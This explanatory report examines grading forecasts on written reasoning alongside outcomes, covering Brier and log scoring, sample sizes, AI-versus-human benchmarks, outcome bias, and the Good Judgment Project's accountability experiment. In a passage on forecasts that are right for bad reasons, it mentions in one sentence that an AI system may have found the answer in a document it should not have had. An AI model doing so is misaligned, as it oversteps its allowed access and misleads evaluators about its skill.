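# Grading forecasts on their reasoning as well as their outcomes

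## Forecasts, written reasoning and what an outcome score can tell

Judgmental forecasting means assigning probabilities to future events for which no settled statistical model exists, such as whether a government will fall, how many cars a company will deliver, or whether two navies will clash. Research groups, intelligence agencies and online platforms run forecasting tournaments, at first for people and now also for AI systems. The organisers usually judge entrants by accuracy alone. They measure how far each probability was from the outcome and average the results over many questions.

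Many forecasters also write a few lines or a few pages explaining why they chose their number. Tournaments tend to collect this text without scoring it. People who propose scoring it, whether with human raters, software or another AI model, worry that accuracy scores arrive late, depend heavily on luck and don't show how the forecaster reached the number. Arithmetic can partly show how justified these worries are.

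### A question, a probability and a rationale

Early in 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus asked AI systems whether OpenAI would file an initial registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before March 15. Filing one is a step towards selling shares to the public. Written criteria defined in advance what would count as a filing. The question's resolution is the moment when the company files or the deadline passes. The answer is then known, and the organisers can score the forecasts.

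Suppose a forecaster answers 10%. The explanation submitted with the number is called the rationale. For this question, the forecaster might write that companies of this size seldom file within ten weeks of the first press reports, that nobody has named a bank, and that the company has given no date. The first reason relies on a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in the past.

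AI systems also produce a reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards its answer, whether or not anyone will read it. The same text can be both a trace and a rationale. Metaculus instructs its own bots to write four things before giving a probability: the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, a scenario that ends in No and a scenario that ends in Yes. Metaculus calls this a rationale, but it is also a trace because the model writes it while working towards the probability. Neither a trace nor a rationale necessarily reflects what produced the forecast.

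Much of the evidence about human forecasters comes from a single programme, Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), which the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) sponsored from 2011 to 2015. IARPA funds research for the US intelligence community. In ACE's four geopolitical forecasting tournaments, five university teams looked for the best ways to get probabilities from crowds and combine them. *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, from one of those teams, gives a sample question from September 2011: who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012?

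That team, the Good Judgment Project, won. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) report in *Forecasting Tournaments* that its best method of combining forecasts was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. It beat the simple average of a control group, untrained volunteers working alone, by 60%. The project assigned its volunteers to different conditions at random, so its data can support claims about causes. Training against common biases improved accuracy by about 10%, and so did working in teams or prediction markets. A later experiment varied whether forecasters had to answer for their reasoning or for their accuracy. IARPA (2017) publicly released millions of the project's forecasts, which is one reason researchers keep using them.

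### Turning a probability into a score

ACE's official measure was the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The forecaster who gave OpenAI a 10% chance of filing in time scores 0.01 if it misses the deadline and 0.81 if it meets it. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

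The squaring matters because it makes honesty the best policy. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is p and reports q. With probability p the event happens and the score is (1 − q)². Otherwise it is q². The score the forecaster expects is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on q, and the squared term is zero only when q = p, so reporting a number above or below p makes the expected score worse. A rule with this property is a proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if no other report does as well.

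A small change can make a proper scoring rule improper. Removing the square from the Brier score leaves the distance between probability and outcome, which *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) lists beside the Brier score as the absolute loss. The expected loss is then p + q(1 − 2p). If the forecaster believes the chance p is above one half, this falls steadily as the stated probability q rises to 1, so a forecaster who believes 70% does best by saying 100%.

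The other common rule is the logarithmic score. In its loss form it is −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it does not. It is also strictly proper, but it penalizes extreme confidence much more heavily when the forecast is wrong. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it 1% and another gave it 0.1%, their Brier scores are 0.98 and 1.00, while their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9. A forecaster who said 0% receives an infinite penalty, which no number of later successes can offset. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), the public platform Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, so their results are not directly comparable.

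Two Brier scores may not be comparable. The meteorologist Glenn Brier's original version, from *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), adds up the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for every possible answer. On a yes/no question that counts the same error twice, so scores run from 0 to 2 and always forecasting 50% earns 0.5. A score of 0.3 is respectable on that scale, but on the 0 to 1 scale it is worse than always forecasting 50%, which earns 0.25. This report uses the 0 to 1 scale unless the text says otherwise. Some authors also flip the sign so that higher is better, and leaderboards often do.

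An average score combines two skills. One is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of events. For example, events that a calibrated forecaster puts at 70% happen about 70% of the time. In a worked example by the forecasting researcher Stephan Kolassa, 30 of the 64 forecasts are for events that happened.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Observed frequency |
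|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| 25% | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| 50% | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| 75% | 12 | 9 | 75% |
| 100% | 8 | 7 | 88% |

The Brier score here is 0.199. Forecasting 47%, the overall frequency, every time would have scored 0.249. Sorting likely events from unlikely ones lowers that by 0.061, and imperfect calibration raises it by 0.012. Statisticians call the sorting term "resolution", which is unrelated to a question resolving. The constant 47% would have been perfectly calibrated but of little use, so calibration alone is a poor target. The choice of scoring rule can also matter a lot. Two events that the forecaster called impossible happened, and one that the forecaster called certain did not. Those misses barely show in the Brier score, which is still decent, but they make the logarithmic score for the whole set infinite.

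### How slowly outcomes separate forecasters

A proper rule rewards the better forecaster on average. How long the average takes to show itself is another matter.

In a long hypothetical series of unrelated questions, each event has a true chance of 0.7. Forecaster A says 0.7 every time and forecaster B says 0.6. When the event happens, A scores 0.09 and B scores 0.16, so A does better by 0.07. When it does not happen, A scores 0.49 and B scores 0.36, so B does better by 0.13. A's expected advantage per question is 0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01. The advantage varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.092, about nine times its expected value. On any single question, B has a 30% chance of scoring better despite being wrong about the event's true chance.

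The noise in the average gap shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. After 100 questions, B would still be leading about 12% of the time. The expected gap reaches 1.96 standard errors, the conventional threshold for statistical significance, at about 323 independent questions. Even then, the observed gap falls short of the threshold about half the time, because luck pushes it below its expected value as often as above. A tournament needs about 660 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

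Smaller errors take many more questions to detect. If B is off by d, the expected gap is d² but the noise is proportional to d, so the number of questions needed is proportional to 1/d². If B forecasts 0.65, the figures quadruple to about 1,290 and 2,640. If B forecasts 0.4, which is a bad forecast, 36 questions are enough for the expected gap to reach the threshold. Outcome scores can therefore identify poor forecasters with far fewer questions than they need to rank good ones. ACE's first two years had a little over 200 questions.

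Outcome scores can still reflect skill. Each year the Good Judgment Project named its top 2% of forecasters superforecasters and put them in teams together. Some experts the project consulted expected the lucky ones to fall back towards the average the following year, but Tetlock and colleagues found no such regression. Luck alone is unlikely to explain this, although the new teams and the flattering label may also have helped. This finding concerns forecaster-level accuracy, a person's average over many questions. A single outcome provides very little evidence of forecast-level accuracy, which is whether any one of that person's forecasts was good.

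A real tournament can contain far fewer separate tests than its question count suggests, because its questions are related. Ten questions about one war may all depend on the same ceasefire, and a forecaster who misjudges the ceasefire gets all ten wrong. Suppose questions come in clusters of ten and the score differences within a cluster have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of the average then rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, and the number of questions needed to compare A and B rises from 323 to about 900.

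A prize for the best score can give forecasters a reason to exaggerate, even when the scoring rule is proper. The proof that honest reporting is the best strategy assumes that forecasters care about their expected score, but a contestant who wants first place cares about beating the others. Suppose two contestants compete for one prize on a single question, and both believe the event has a 70% chance of happening. If both report 0.7, they tie. If one reports 0.8 instead, their expected Brier score worsens from 0.21 to 0.22, but they win outright if the event happens, which by their own estimate is 70% likely. In a large field with a single prize, the incentive to exaggerate can be strong, because a cautious, accurate entry will probably lose to a bold one that gets lucky.

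In its Spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus ranked bots by the sum of their scores instead of the average, partly to stop entrants from winning on a few lucky answers. Two bots whose averages would have put them in the top five had answered only 51 and 137 of the 297 scored questions, and they finished 41st and 21st.

### Where AI forecasters stand in late 2026

The same arithmetic applies to the comparison between people and machines, which has become very close. Metaculus' FutureEval series compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The head-to-head score is 100 times the difference between the two teams' logarithmic scores, averaged over the yes/no questions that both answered. A negative score means the professionals did better. The intervals below come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, and the summer figure comes from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval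 Summer 2026 Results*.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | not significant (p = 0.935) |

A gap of 0.26 points is tiny, about the difference on a yes/no question between giving the eventual outcome 70.2% and giving it 70%. The p-value of 0.935 means that if the teams were exactly equal, a gap at least this large would appear in more than nine seasons out of ten. That p-value puts the gap at about 0.08 standard errors, so a tournament would need several hundred times as many questions for a gap of this size to be significant. Individual professionals still do well. Four of the ten beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring,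 and professionals took six of the top ten places, also down from nine.

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, provides similar evidence. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported that superforecasters were still ahead of the best model, which had a Brier score of 0.101. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top entry, from the company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41 against the hypothesis of equal accuracy, and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. The institute acknowledges that failing to find a difference is weaker than showing there is none. It last collected superforecasters' predictions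 in 2024 and has relied on statistical extrapolation since then.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this, comparing the result to a race against runners who left the track two years ago. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a commercial interest, but the objection is fair. It applies most strongly to the benchmark's market questions, which come from prediction platforms and call for judgment about one-off events. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, counts only 57 resolved market questions behind the human score. FutureEval avoids this weakness because its professionals and bots answer the same questions in the same season. Together, the two results suggest that the best AI systems forecast ordinary questions about as well as the best people, and that nobody can yet say which is slightly ahead.

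Alexander (2026) agrees in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats top human performance on traditional questions. But he reports that specialists at the Forecasting Research Institute think it still trails superforecasters on conditional questions, which ask how likely one thing is if another happens. The specialists are building a benchmark to measure the gap.

ForecastBench's accuracy score cannot show whether a forecaster copied the market price. Forecasters on its market questions can see a recent price, and Dominus calculated that submitting it unchanged would score 70.93 on the benchmark's index, where higher is better and answering 50% to every question scores 50. Superforecasters score 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6. The benchmark's own baseline models score 68.1 when given the price and 51.5 without it, so most of their apparent skill came from the price, and they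 would have done better by copying it. Of 527 entries tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after correction for the number of tests. Dominus notes that a forecast close to the price does not prove copying, since a forecaster can reach the same number independently. Because both forecasts would get the same score, only some record of how the forecaster reached the number could distinguish them.

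### What a reasoning grade might be for

A reasoning grade is any score that a person, a program or an AI model gives to a rationale or a reasoning trace. People want these grades for different purposes, and a grade that works for one purpose may be useless for another.

One purpose of grading reasoning is to predict accuracy before a question resolves. Someone with twenty forecasts about next year's elections would like to know now which to trust, and some questions resolve too late for anyone to score at all. If forecasts with better-graded rationales tend to get lower Brier scores, the grade can substitute for the outcome or help to weight the forecasts. Leading systems already do something similar. Cassi's, for example, gathers forecasts from several models and has another model analyse their reasoning before it produces a final number. To test whether grades predict accuracy, a study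 would grade the rationales before the questions resolve and later compare the grades with the Brier scores. A careful study would also check whether the grade identifies a forecaster's better forecasts or only the better forecasters, who may write well every time.

Grading reasoning might also improve forecasters, because outcomes alone give them little feedback. A person who said 70% and scored 0.49 knows that the event did not happen, but cannot tell from that whether 70% was a mistake. A comment that the rationale ignored the base rate gives them something to fix. The gains from training in the Good Judgment Project suggest that people can learn to reason better about forecasts, though the project taught them methods and did not grade their rationales. Showing that grades improve forecasters requires experiments in which some forecasters receive grades and others do not, since grades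 could correlate strongly with accuracy without teaching forecasters anything.

Written reasoning can also help the reader. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, argues that a bare probability is often more useful to researchers studying accuracy than to someone making a decision, who needs to know why an event is likely and what would make it more or less so. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, Preseen, and has a commercial reason to like explanations, but the complaint is reasonable. Some publishers already include reasoning with their forecasts. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) gives probabilities from experts, the Metaculus community and AI, along with the written reasoning of three AI forecasters. A grade for this purpose should reward whatever helps the reader understand or decide, which may have little to do with how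 good the probability is.

Dominus quotes a superforecaster's rationale from ForecastBench: "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Few entrants beat the market, so this may be an excellent sign of accuracy, but a reader learns nothing from it about what drives the event.

The last purpose is to find forecasts that were right for bad reasons. If an event has a true chance of 60% and someone says 95%, then 60% of the time that person scores 0.0025, better than the 0.16 of a colleague who said 60%. An AI system may have found the answer in a document that it should not have had, or two mistakes in a calculation may have cancelled out. Such successes will not reliably repeat, and a reader who took them for skill would rely on the wrong forecaster next time. It is just as important to find forecasts that were well reasoned but unlucky, since these get poor outcome scores. Grading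 for this purpose requires the most from the written reasoning, because it helps only if the stated reasons contributed to the forecast.

### Outcome bias

People are bad at separating good reasoning from good luck once they know how things turned out. The standard demonstration is Baron and Hershey (1988), *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, which defines outcome bias as letting a decision's result affect the judgment of its quality when the result has no bearing on that quality.

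In their first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable). One case described a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. The physician decided to operate. The students gave the decision an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died, although the physician had the same information in both versions.

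Across all the matched pairs, success raised ratings by 0.70 points. Students rated the successful version higher in 44% of pairs and the failed version higher in 9%. They rated the rest equally, often because they remembered and repeated their earlier answer, so the design probably understated the effect. In the experiments where Baron and Hershey asked, people said that outcomes should not count but still let them affect their ratings. The 0.70-point difference comes from a very small sample of 20 students, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated that experiment with 692 online participants and found the bias again.

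Baron and Hershey point out that a judge who does not know what the decision maker knew can fairly treat a bad result as a hint of bad judgment. They had to tell their students everything relevant, including the 8%, for any effect of the outcome to count as bias. Someone grading a forecast that is only a number has little except the outcome to go on. A rationale brings the grader closer to the students' position, because it sets out the forecaster's evidence and how much weight it got. The outcome should then matter less to the grade, but the experiment suggests that it will still have an effect. Whoever grades the case for a 10% chance of an OpenAI filing should therefore do it before the deadline, or at least without knowing whether the company filed.

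## What happens when forecasters are judged on their reasoning

Forecasters who know that someone will grade their reasoning may research the question more widely, or they may write whatever they expect the grader to like. Psychologists study these effects in research on accountability, the expectation of having to justify oneself to others. People answer for how they reached a judgment under process accountability, only for its accuracy under outcome accountability, and for both under hybrid accountability.

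In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) write that intelligence agencies must predict events that may be unpredictable, and are blamed for both missed threats and false alarms. They call this "accountability ping-pong" and argue that it encourages symbolic reforms over real ones. Judging analysts on process seems like a fair way to avoid this problem, because it does not punish bad luck. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) presents the arguments of both supporters and critics of this approach. The critics worry that employees will follow the approved procedure and then use it as an excuse when they get things wrong.

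### The laboratory case for judging process

For decades the laboratory evidence seemed to favour process. Later researchers often cite *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), a large review of the field, for the view that judging people on their process improves their judgment and judging them on outcomes tends to harm it. Patil and colleagues list some of the findings behind this view. People who had to justify their process put less money into failing projects, searched more thoroughly for information and gave better-calibrated probabilities. The usual explanation is that judging people on outcomes adds stress without guidance. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996), who produced the calibration result, compared it to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter.

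Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, point out that process accountability improved calibration in only one of Siegel-Jacobs and Yates's two experiments. In the other, it improved discrimination, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Process accountability did not improve overall accuracy.

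The benefit also depends on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three experiments in which people made judgments from several clues. In the simpler tasks, each clue added a fixed amount to the answer, and people accountable for process did better than people accountable for outcomes. In the more complex tasks, the meaning of one clue depended on the others, and people accountable for process did no better. De Langhe and colleagues explain that process accountability helps people weigh clues one at a time but does not improve judgments based on resemblance to remembered cases. Geopolitical questions seem closer to the complex tasks, since the meaning of a troop movement depends on who ordered it and what else is happening.

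Experiments that only compare process with outcome accountability cannot show whether judging process helps or judging outcomes hurts. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore included people who did not have to justify anything. In their second experiment, 110 people in Basel learned to judge how poisonous pictured bugs were, on a scale from 0 to 50. The right answer was 4a + 3b + 2c + d, where each letter stood for a visible feature, such as leg length or number of spots, scored from 0 to 5. Participants were not told the formula and had to learn from feedback on 250 judgments. After each of 20 randomly chosen judgments, half the participants had to explain their answer well enough for someone else to reproduce it. Everyone then judged new bugs without feedback.

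Justification should have helped here, because each clue added a fixed amount. But people who justified their judgments had an average error of 6.2 points, compared with 5.8 for the others, and the data were about eleven times as likely if justification didn't improve accuracy as if it did. Another experiment, with 144 people and a more complex formula, also found no effect. In both experiments, how informative people's explanations were was almost unrelated to how accurate they became. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that earlier studies may have found a difference because outcome accountability made people worse. But their own participants all earned money for accurate answers, so they all had some outcome accountability.

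Patil and colleagues see two problems in how laboratories usually compared the two systems. One is that experimenters seldom told the process group what a good process was, while the outcome group often knew the standard, such as the predictions of a statistical model. People who do not know what their judge wants tend to consider more sides of a question. In *Hour of Judgment*, Sluga describes an early demonstration by Tetlock, who asked people for their views on controversial issues. They leaned towards the audience's opinion when they knew it, and thought in more complex ways when they did not. Forecasters who have seen a marking scheme know what their judge wants, so publishing one may remove the uncertainty that produced the laboratory benefit.

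The other problem is that the experiments set a different tone for each group. Process groups usually expected an interview about their thinking, which may have made them feel respected, while many outcome groups got only a bonus for good answers. Sluga also cites a failed attempt to replicate an influential experiment on commitment to failing projects. When researchers first tested forecasters over a long period, the laboratory evidence for judging process was weaker than its reputation suggested.

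### The forecasting experiment of 2014–15

The Good Judgment Project ran that test in the last year of ACE, between August 2014 and June 2015, and published the results in 2017. It randomly assigned 1,850 forecasters to process, outcome or hybrid accountability. About a third worked alone and the rest worked in teams. They could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015. They could add a written rationale and change their forecast until the question resolved. Most were American men with a university degree, and 39% had taken part the year before.

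All 1,850 forecasters took the same 90-minute online course before the project assigned them to groups. The course's name, CHAMPS KNOW, is an acronym for ten pieces of advice.

| Letter | Advice |
|---|---|
| C | Comparison classes: find similar past events and work out the base rate |
| H | Hunt for information |
| A | Adjust forecasts as news arrives and time passes |
| M | Mathematical and statistical models: look for ones that fit the question |
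| P | Post-mortems: review past mistakes and successes |
| S | Select the questions where effort is most likely to pay off |
| K | Know the power players, including their goals and constraints |
| N | Norms and protocols: learn the rules that institutions follow |
| O | Other perspectives: watch for pressure from below, such as populist movements |
| W | Wildcards: remember that some uncertainty will always remain |

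The project then told each group how it would be judged. The outcome group was told to aim for accuracy, using any method they liked. The process group would be judged only on the quality of their process, and bad luck on a question would not lower their scores. The hybrid group's score would be half process and half accuracy.

The experimenters expected process accountability to help at first, because good standard practice protects people from common mistakes. They expected it to fall behind later, as forecasters under outcome accountability discovered what worked. A related paper, *Accountability Systems and Group Norms* (Patil, Tetlock and Mellers, 2017), distinguishes two errors that people make in changing conditions: sticking too closely to the rules and straying too far from them. The worry was that process accountability would encourage people to stick too closely.

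### How the project scored process

Process scores ran from 0 to 100, and half the points came from activity. The experimenters searched three years of earlier tournament data for behaviour that went with accuracy, and chose four measures:

- the average number of forecasts per question
- the average number of hyperlinks in each rationale
- clicks on links to news stories within the platform
- the number of "key comments", which were the rationales that forecasters themselves marked as especially useful

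Team members could also earn credit for work such as replying to teammates. Forecasters knew roughly how the activity score worked but not which behaviours counted, so they could not easily game it.

Ratings by other forecasters supplied the remaining 50 points. The raters had taken the CHAMPS KNOW course but were not competing with the people they rated. On average, nearly eleven raters read each key comment, without seeing its author or the accompanying probability. They scored it from one to five for how much it helped them with their own forecast and how insightfully it used the training. The project corrected the ratings for harsh and lenient raters.

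In each half of the process score, the lowest forecaster received 0 and the highest received 50. A forecaster could therefore score 60 with 45 points for constant updating and linking and only 15 for the quality of the writing, or the reverse. This means the process score measured more than reasoning. Under hybrid accountability, the peer ratings made up only a quarter of the total.

### The effect on accuracy

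The project compared the three groups by averaging each group's forecasts for every day a question was open and scoring the averages as if each group were a single forecaster. It used the older Brier scale, which runs from 0 to 2. The table also shows the share of forecasters who stayed in the study, with solo and team forecasters combined, and how often a rationale led its reader to change a forecast.

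| Judged on | Brier score of the group average (0 to 2) | Stayed in the study | Readings that changed the reader's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.33 | 80% | 10.6% |
| Hybrid | 0.30 | 81% | 9.9% |
| Outcome | 0.28 | 85% | 8.2% |

The group judged on process did worst. It trailed the outcome group by about 0.05, or half that on the 0 to 1 scale. Across 135 questions the gap was 3.6 standard errors, well past the usual threshold for significance. That calculation treats the questions as unrelated, which they were not. If they came in clusters of ten with a correlation of 0.2, as in the earlier example, the gap would fall to about 2.2 standard errors, which is still just significant.

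The outcome group's lead over the process group also grew by about 0.04 between a question's opening and its close. The lead was somewhat larger on questions that appeared later in the season, although this trend was weaker. Individual forecasters in the two groups were about equally accurate on early questions, but those in the outcome group were more accurate on later ones. Process accountability did not bring the early benefit that the experimenters had expected, but it did hurt accuracy later.

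Individual forecasters in the two groups differed much less than the group averages did. The typical process forecaster's Brier score was only 0.018 worse than the typical outcome forecaster's, a barely significant difference. The difference was not significant when accuracy was measured as the plain distance between forecast and outcome.

An identity from statistics suggests why the group averages could differ by more. Suppose the members of a group give different probabilities q for the same event, with average m, and the outcome is o. Then

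average of (q − o)² = (m − o)² + variance of q.

The error of the group average is the average member's error minus the spread of their forecasts. On the 0 to 2 scale, every term doubles. If the individual scores differed by 0.018 and the group scores by about 0.05, the process group's forecasts were probably more alike, so fewer of their errors cancelled out. That would fit the worry about conformity. But the project's two analyses weighted forecasters and days differently, so this is only a guess. Comparing the spread in each group directly would settle it.

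Forecasters could also tag the CHAMPS KNOW concepts they had used, and they tagged an average of 1.6 per rationale. Those who tagged more concepts were more accurate, and the link was about equally strong in all three groups. Yet the process group, which had the most reason to follow the checklist, was the least accurate.

A reasoning grade can predict accuracy well and still be a poor thing to reward, because the habits it measures may not cause accuracy. A conscientious forecaster might update often because the news keeps changing, while someone who updates to earn points may become no more accurate. The activity half of the process score has this weakness. The experimenters chose its measures because these had predicted accuracy in years when nobody was scored on them.

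### The effect on readers

The process group was more persuasive. The raters were also forecasters, and after reading a rationale they could change their own probabilities and say which rationale had prompted the change. The project's example is a question about whether anyone would officially announce a no-fly zone over Syria before March 2015. One forecaster put the chance at 15% and wrote that a no-fly zone would need hundreds of aircraft, cost about $1 billion a month and lack a legal basis. A reader who had said 30% moved to 15%. No announcement came, so the reader's Brier score on the 0 to 2 scale improved from 0.18 to 0.045.

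Rationales from the process group led readers to change their forecasts in 10.6% of readings, compared with 8.2% for the outcome group. About 85% of all these changes were improvements, and the average improvement was about the same for both groups' rationales. The process group therefore prompted about 24 more changes per thousand readings, of which roughly 20 made the reader more accurate and 4 less accurate. Some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway, because forecasters learn more as a deadline approaches.

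The same rationales also got higher ratings, but the advantage mostly disappeared once the experimenters accounted for length and the number of checklist concepts. Process accountability apparently led people to write more and explain more of what they had considered. Readers benefited because they changed their forecasts more often after reading these explanations, though each change helped them no more than one prompted by the outcome group. An organisation whose analysts mainly inform other people might accept slightly less accurate forecasts in exchange for this benefit to readers. It would need to check that the explanations also make its own readers more accurate, since the readers in this experiment were trained forecasters trying to be accurate.

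### How far the result goes

The experiment is much stronger evidence about forecasting than the laboratory studies, but several features of its design limit what it can show. The biggest limitation concerns the comparison with no accountability. Forecasters who were not held accountable had a group Brier score of 0.41, while an outcome-accountable group on the same platform scored 0.28. The experimenters combine this with the main result to infer that outcome accountability improved accuracy about twice as much as process accountability did.

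That inference is weak. The project recruited the people on that platform separately, through press coverage, and says it did not assign people to the no-accountability group at random. That group also received no training or feedback. The lack of training probably does not explain its poor score, because among forecasters held accountable for outcomes, those without training did as well as those with it, but the lack of feedback might. Every group in the main pool of 1,850 had some form of accountability, so the experiment does not show whether process accountability helped those forecasters at all.

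The comparison between the process and outcome groups is much better, because the project did assign those at random. But feedback differed there too. The outcome group received accuracy scores as questions resolved, about three times a month. The process group received ratings of their rationales once a month, except in the first three months, when they saw examples of good rationales instead. They learned how each question turned out, but did not get their detailed Brier scores until the season ended. The outcome group may have done better because accuracy was their goal, or because they had earlier and more precise information about their accuracy.

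Dropout could also have affected the results, since a fifth of the process group left, compared with about 15% of the outcome group. If the people who left were unusually good or bad forecasters, their leaving could have shifted the small individual difference in either direction. The project's published sample of the feedback letter to the process group says at the start that they will be judged on "the accuracy of your forecasts", but then describes only process measures. If forecasters received that wording, it probably made the groups behave more alike and so hid part of the real difference.

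The experimenters tried only one version of process accountability, and half of its score measured activity. They acknowledge that they had one chance to design each system, and that critics can always call the losing version unfairly weak. They reply that the criteria were far from arbitrary, since earlier experiments had shown that the training improved accuracy, and that few organisations test their guidelines so carefully. They also kept the rules loose, urging forecasters to decide for themselves which advice suited a question.

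This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the project set process accountability up to fail. It is weaker evidence that the checklist was worth following that year, because the trained outcome group scored 0.277 and the untrained one 0.269, which is not a significant difference. It also doesn't show what would happen if the whole process score depended on the quality of the argument.

The hybrid group is the most relevant to anyone thinking of adding a reasoning grade to an outcome score. Its members were not detectably less accurate than those judged on outcomes alone, and their rationales changed readers' forecasts about a fifth more often. However, the estimate of individual accuracy is imprecise and does not rule out a loss as large as the process group's. The hybrid group's average forecast was also about 0.02 worse than the outcome group's. The project gave process and accuracy equal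 weight throughout, so it did not test whether giving process less weight would have kept the benefit to readers with a smaller loss of accuracy.

### Where judging process might do better

The experimenters suggest that process accountability may suit work where coordination matters most, or where standard practice reliably produces good results. They add that such work is often easy to hand over to an algorithm.

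*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022), a meta-analysis of nine experiments by nursing researchers, appears to support this. It found no significant difference overall, but outcome accountability did better on complex tasks, by about half a standard deviation, and process accountability did better on simple tasks, by nearly one standard deviation. However, only three of the nine tasks counted as simple, and results varied widely within both categories. The Good Judgment Project's experiment was the largest of the nine, so the meta-analysis does not independently confirm it. The list of studies also repeats that experiment's participant numbers for an unrelated computer simulation, apparently by mistake.

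*The Accountable Animal* (2015), a dissertation from Rotterdam, reports that process accountability lowered performance on tasks that depend on feeling or sudden insight, because people avoided ways of thinking that they could not easily explain. A forecaster with long experience of a region might also struggle to justify a sound hunch. The effect of guidance can also depend on how people are judged. In *How accountability type influences information search processes and decision quality*, Dalla Via, Perego and van Rinsum (2018) gave some participants an explanation of cause and effect in the problem they were working on. People judged on outcomes needed this explanation to make good decisions, while people judged on process searched for less information when they had it and decided no better. A checklist is a different kind of guidance, but the result suggests that giving everyone the same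 guidance could favour those judged on outcomes.

Better feedback might also change the result. The experimenters suggest telling forecasters how well they applied each part of the checklist, which would be more useful than one monthly number.

The tournament also suited outcome accountability unusually well. It had more than 130 questions with clear answers that resolved throughout the season, so forecasters could keep learning from their results. The experimenters leave open whether outcome accountability would do as well with fewer chances to learn. A forecaster working on questions that resolve in twenty years would have almost no outcome scores to learn from.

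## What human readers reward when they rate rationales

When outcomes come too late to learn from, the simplest substitute is to have people read and rate the rationales. Most forecasting questions eventually resolve, and researchers can then check whether the rationales that readers rated highly came with better forecasts.

### How raters work

An organiser who wants human ratings has to decide who reads the rationales, what they see, what they look for and how to combine their marks. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) describes a Good Judgment Project accountability experiment in which raters read rationales as "tips" for questions they were forecasting themselves, with the writer's name and probability hidden. Hiding the name keeps the writer's reputation from affecting the mark, and hiding the probability makes it harder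 for raters to reward people who agree with them. But raters then can't tell whether the reasons fit the probability. If two people give the same good reasons to expect a ceasefire, but one forecasts 5% and the other 80%, their rationales look equally good.

On the five-point scale described in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a 1 meant that the rationale was not at all useful and made no use of CHAMPS KNOW, the project's checklist. A 5 meant that it was extremely useful and integrated the checklist very well. The scale therefore mixes usefulness with use of the checklist, so it is unclear what mark a rater should give a bare link to a court ruling that tells the reader something decisive.

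Some raters are also harsher than others. For each rater, the project calculated the average difference between their marks and the marks other people gave the same rationales, then subtracted it from each of the rater's marks. If a rater's marks averaged 0.8 below everyone else's, a 3 became 3.8. Comparing marks for the same rationales matters because a rater who happened to get weak ones would otherwise look harsh. The project then averaged the corrected marks for each rationale. The correction doesn't help with a rater who gives almost everything a 3, or one who cares about different things from everyone else.

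### Prizes for written reasoning

Platforms that pay for good reasoning usually simply have judges pick the best comments. Under Metaculus's competition rules, last modified in June 2025, an algorithm awards prizes for accuracy unless the competition's page announces a panel of judges with published criteria. Metaculus split the $5,000 for its Metaculus Cup between a forecasting prize, based on scores over time, and a commenting prize for the ten best comments.

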